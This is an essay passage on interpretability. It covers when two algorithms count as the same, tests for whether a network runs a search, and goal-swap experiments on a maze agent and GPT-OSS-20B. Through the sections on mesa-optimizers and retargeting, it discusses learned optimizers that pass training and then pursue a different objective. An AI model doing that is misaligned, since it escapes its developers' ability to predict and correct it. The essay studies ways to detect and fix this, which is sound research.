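So far we have assumed that we can tell when two algorithms are different. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, one version takes remainders and gets 12, 6 and 0. The other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger and gets 30, 12, 6 and 6. Both give the answer 6, and most people would call both Euclid's algorithm, even though the second takes more steps.

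On a very simple machine, the natural way to find a remainder is to subtract repeatedly, so the version with remainders and the version with subtraction can become the same program. The first is then a coarser description of the second, and it would make no sense to ask which one the machine really runs.

Blass and colleagues also think the answer depends on why we are asking. A difference in memory use may matter to someone programming a phone but not to a mathematician who wants the idea for a proof. Even one person's judgments may be inconsistent. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks. If every stack holds one paper, this is mergesort, and if a single stack holds them all, it is insertion sort. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough of these small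 changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

We can connect breadth-first search to value iteration in the same way. At each step, let the algorithm label the unreached places next to the frontier and also recompute the entries of m other places from their neighbours. This is breadth-first search when m = 0, and value iteration starting from infinity when m is large enough to include all the other places. There is no obvious value of m at which the name should change.

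This is a problem for naming the algorithm, but much less of one for causal abstraction. Once we specify which m places the algorithm recomputes, we have a causal model with its own predictions, which we can test without deciding what to call the algorithm.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying what that algorithm is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't seem to affect its behaviour on the task. They check how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. The two networks get a high score if one resembles the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants.

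Sun and Toneva tested the method on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers for six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks that ran the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method can also indicate how closely two algorithms are related. They argue that equivalence only makes sense once we have chosen a level of detail, and they don't claim to have found a notion of sameness that applies at every level.

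Their method might not work for search on maps where every road has length 1. On those maps, breadth-first search and value iteration can produce the same labels at every step, so two networks could have very similar activations and still respond differently when we change an entry. A high score would then show that the networks belong to the same broad class, but not which update rule either uses.

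### Claiming a class of algorithms

Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control a network. That is reasonable as long as the remaining explanations agree on the cases we care about. If they disagree in those cases, we can't rely on any one of them to predict the network's behavior.

When several algorithms pass, the safer claim is therefore about the class they form. The class still has to exclude something, because "some algorithm that finds shortest paths" would also include a lookup table. Suppose the first two separating tests on the seven-place map (the road of length 3 and the state copied from the map with D–G) have left only Bellman-Ford and value iteration. We could then say that the network repeatedly recomputes each place's distance from those of its neighbours and predict that it will correct a distance that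 is too high, but we would not yet know whether it will correct one that is too low.

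## What would a verified search algorithm show about mesa-optimizer risk?

People who worry about mesa-optimizers want to know whether a network searches at all and, if it does, what it searches for. They have little reason to care whether it runs Bellman-Ford or value iteration.

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition. Its search uses the mesa-objective, while training rewards the base objective. If the two differ, the model can score well in training and then competently pursue something else.

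The definition of an optimizer concerns a system's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people searched for a design that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. An observer could still say that the cap maximises the objective "behave like a bottle cap". Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred from behaviour a behavioural objective. Arguably everything has one, so having one doesn't make a system an optimizer.

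### What a verified breadth-first search would establish

The definition requires a space of options, a search through it, and an objective represented inside the model. A network that passed every test for a backward breadth-first search on the seven-place map would meet the first two requirements, because its options are the routes on the map and it searches through them.

The third requirement is harder to judge. The network's labels are distances to G, so it represents a goal during the run, but that goal comes from the question. If we ask for a route to E, it searches for E instead. The definition, read literally, may cover this network, but the network has no objective of its own that persists across questions, except perhaps "find a short route to the requested place", which is what its developers wanted.

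A forward breadth-first search fits even less well. It only checks whether each place it reaches is the goal, so it needs no variable that scores routes. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and give this as one reason it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that is trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door, where every door in training happens to be red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things. Both versions could run the same breadth-first search and pass the same tests for it. They would behave differently only in a maze with, say, a blue door and a red chair.

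### Swapping the goal

We can find out what a network is searching for by changing its goal and checking whether the search changes too. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes similar experiments on animals, in which psychologists move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, they take this as evidence that it had a goal rather than a habit.

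In a network, we can change the goal without changing the maze. On the seven-place map, we take a run with goal E as the source and a run with goal G as the base. Before the first step, we copy the activations that supposedly hold the goal. The finished labels should then change from the first row to the second:

| Goal | S | A | B | C | D | E | G | Move from S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
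| G | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| E | 3 | – | 2 | – | 1 | 0 | – | B |

If the copied activations held only a preferred first move, the network would also switch to B, but its labels would not change. We can therefore use the labels to check whether the whole search has been redirected.

This test finds where the search gets its destination. For the network that learned from red doors, we also want to know the rule that picks the destination, but interchange interventions can copy only what differs between two runs. If the rule is fixed in the weights, it is the same in every run, so no source input can supply a different one.

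We can change what the rule responds to without changing the rule. Suppose E has a blue door and G has a red chair. We copy the activations for colour so that the network treats E as red and G as not red. If the network searches for red things, the label 0 should move from G to E, and the other labels should change to match. If it searches for doors, E already has the label 0, and no label should change. To replace the rule itself, we would have to edit the weights or override their effect on every run.

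The Sokoban experiments did not include this test. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route but not its targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mostly mark the targets. Those channels would be a natural place to try a goal swap.

### The maze agent and the cheese

In the best-known example of a goal swap in a trained network, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the mouse's network, which has 3.5 million parameters and no memory between moves.

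In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square, always guessing "cheese" would have predicted the agent's choice 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice depends partly on the layout. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that compared only path lengths would ignore that distance, but this one might still use a search to find its way to whichever target it chooses.

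About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

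These swaps are interchange interventions on the goal's location. The 40% measures how often the move changed, not whether it changed to the correct move for the new location, so it is not an IIA. In some mazes, the correct move would have been the same for both locations.

Mini and colleagues also redirected the agent by removing the cheese and setting a single activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, to a large positive value at the square where they wanted the agent to go. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to that square. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. On a path of ten moves, 0.695 per move gives only a 2.6% chance of going straight there, so the control was partial. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, which suggests that the network has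 other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

The edits may not have changed the agent's goal. The channels may only record where the cheese is, in which case the agent was still seeking cheese but using the wrong location. Another of their experiments fits this reading. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese during the run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often acted as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the same difference had no effect. A changed objective would make the agent look for something other than cheese. Their edit that pushed it towards the top-right corner comes closer to that, though subtracting this edit didn't make it avoid the corner.

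### A goal swap in a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text drawing of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Probes could usually decode the goal's location to within two squares.

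Arghal and colleagues then copied activations from runs in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they copied activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer. Neither result isolates a goal, because replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and doing so at the last token practically copies the answer. They call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal link unresolved.

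Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests also show how a goal in the prompt can conflict with habits from training. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A search aimed only at the goal square would ignore the key, so a causal model of this agent would need a variable for the key's influence.

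### Retargeting a model's search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes goal swapping to make AI safe. We would find the model's internal concept for what we want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends", then find its search process and make that concept the search's target. This assumes that the model has usable versions of our concepts and a search with a replaceable target. If both assumptions hold, goal swapping would remove any gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, because we would set the target directly. We would still have to choose a good target, and according to the post, the method isn't robust enough for a superintelligence.

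In the comments, one reader objected that an efficient search depends on heuristics made for its goal. A*, for example, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which route to extend next, so a new goal needs a new estimate. The author replied that a system can generate such estimates automatically. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for instance, gives the straight-line distance, which works for any destination. Another reader brought up the chess program Stockfish, whose heuristics are all designed for winning. If we wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its heuristics for picking promising moves would be useless.

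Moving a destination within a maze leaves the geometry intact, while replacing "win" with "collect pawns" changes what makes a position good. Successfully swapping one destination for another is therefore weak evidence that we could give a model an entirely different kind of objective. Experimenters should also test swaps on hard mazes, where a search that has lost its heuristics is more likely to fail.

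Another problem raised in the discussion is that a search found in a large model may be a subroutine that the model calls with one subgoal after another. The first reader didn't count such a system as a mesa-optimizer, because the subroutine has no fixed objective. The author would retarget only the "outermost call", which sets the overall task. A verified breadth-first search could easily be one of the inner calls. It would then resemble our graph searcher, and the objective that matters would lie in whatever part chooses the destinations.

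### The case for verifying search

If a model does run a search for a fixed objective, knowing the search algorithm and the objective would help us predict what it will do in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective when conditions change, because it computes its actions from that objective. If we had found the rule "red", we could predict, before the agent ever encountered a red chair, that it would walk past a blue door to reach one, which we couldn't predict from its behavior in training.

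The network might still stop searching in those new situations, as a network that searches only near the goal would on larger maps. No set of tests rules this out. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, but an account of the mechanism can at least suggest where to look for failures. For example, a network that searches one step per layer may fail on routes with more moves than it has layers.

Examining a model's internals can also help show whether it fails because it lacks the ability or because it isn't pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's map of the grid and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two of the four moves on an open grid often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves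 would count as right by chance even on a badly decoded map. Overall, the decoded maps also fitted the model's moves slightly worse than the real grids did (82.5% against about 87%).

There is also a theoretical reason to expect search in more general models. Hubinger and colleagues imagine N situations that each need a different policy. Training can spend P bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Building a model that can do x bits of search itself costs f(x) of these, and the rest has to be divided among all the situations. Each situation therefore gets

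(P − f(x))/N + x.

In the toy model in "Risks from Learned Optimization", another bit of search is worth having if it takes fewer than N bits of optimization from training, where N is the number of situations the network must handle. The limit is therefore much higher for a network that faces a million situations than for one that faces ten. The paper also predicts that pressure for speed will favor heuristics worked out during training, since they are quicker to use than a search.

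### The case against relying on it

A model could pursue a harmful goal without running any search we would recognise. The maze agent heads for the corner in mazes it has never seen, and Mini and colleagues could partly steer it, but they didn't show that it searches. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Even if a model does search, the search might have little effect on what it does. The reader who raised the problem of heuristics suggested that a model might generate ten plans and choose the best. How it generates the plans would then matter most, and redirecting the final choice might not make the model safe.

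Defenders of the focus on search can reply that heuristics should break down in unfamiliar situations, where a search can work out a new answer. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* raises the possibility that dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, in which case a model without one might not be very dangerous. This hypothesis is reasonable, but relying on it to declare a model safe would be risky. The maze agent coped with cheese placed where none had appeared during training, although the mazes were of a familiar kind.

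A negative result is also hard to interpret. A network that fails the tests for breadth-first search, value iteration and minimax may still be running one of them in a form that our alignment map missed, or it may be running another algorithm, such as the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found.

Goal swaps partly solve this problem because they don't require us to know the algorithm. If changing one part of a network makes it head for a new destination from many starting places and around new obstacles, that part helps to set a goal, whatever procedure comes after it. Someone mainly concerned about risk may therefore want to look for the goal before the algorithm. A failed goal swap is ambiguous, though, because a network can represent its goal in several places, as the maze agent seems to, and changing one of them may not be enough.

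A positive result need not be alarming either, since route planners also run searches and people don't worry about their intentions. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about objectives and search procedures that generalise to the real world, but a breadth-first search over a map in the prompt can consider only the roads on that map.

### From small networks to frontier models

Arghal and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B partly for its "manageable size", although it is thousands of times larger than the maze agent or the tree-climbing transformer. They tried to swap the model's goal at a single layer and failed, even though the task was much simpler than the ones people now give to AI agents.

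*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what we understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, but a list of features is still far from a tested account of how a model updates a search state. The survey also lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and a claim that "we looked for search and found none" could easily produce such confidence.

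The problem is harder with models that reason in text before they answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while the next move became easier to decode. Some of the planning may have happened in the reasoning text. Testing the activations only before or after the reasoning would miss that planning.

Researchers can still use small networks to find out whether the tests are worth scaling up. They could adapt the blind test proposed earlier, between breadth-first search and value iteration. They would train two networks to run the same search, one for doors and one for red things, and give the tester only mazes in which every door is red and nothing else is red. If the tester could predict from interventions which network would walk past a blue door, that would be evidence that verification can reveal an objective before behaviour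 does.
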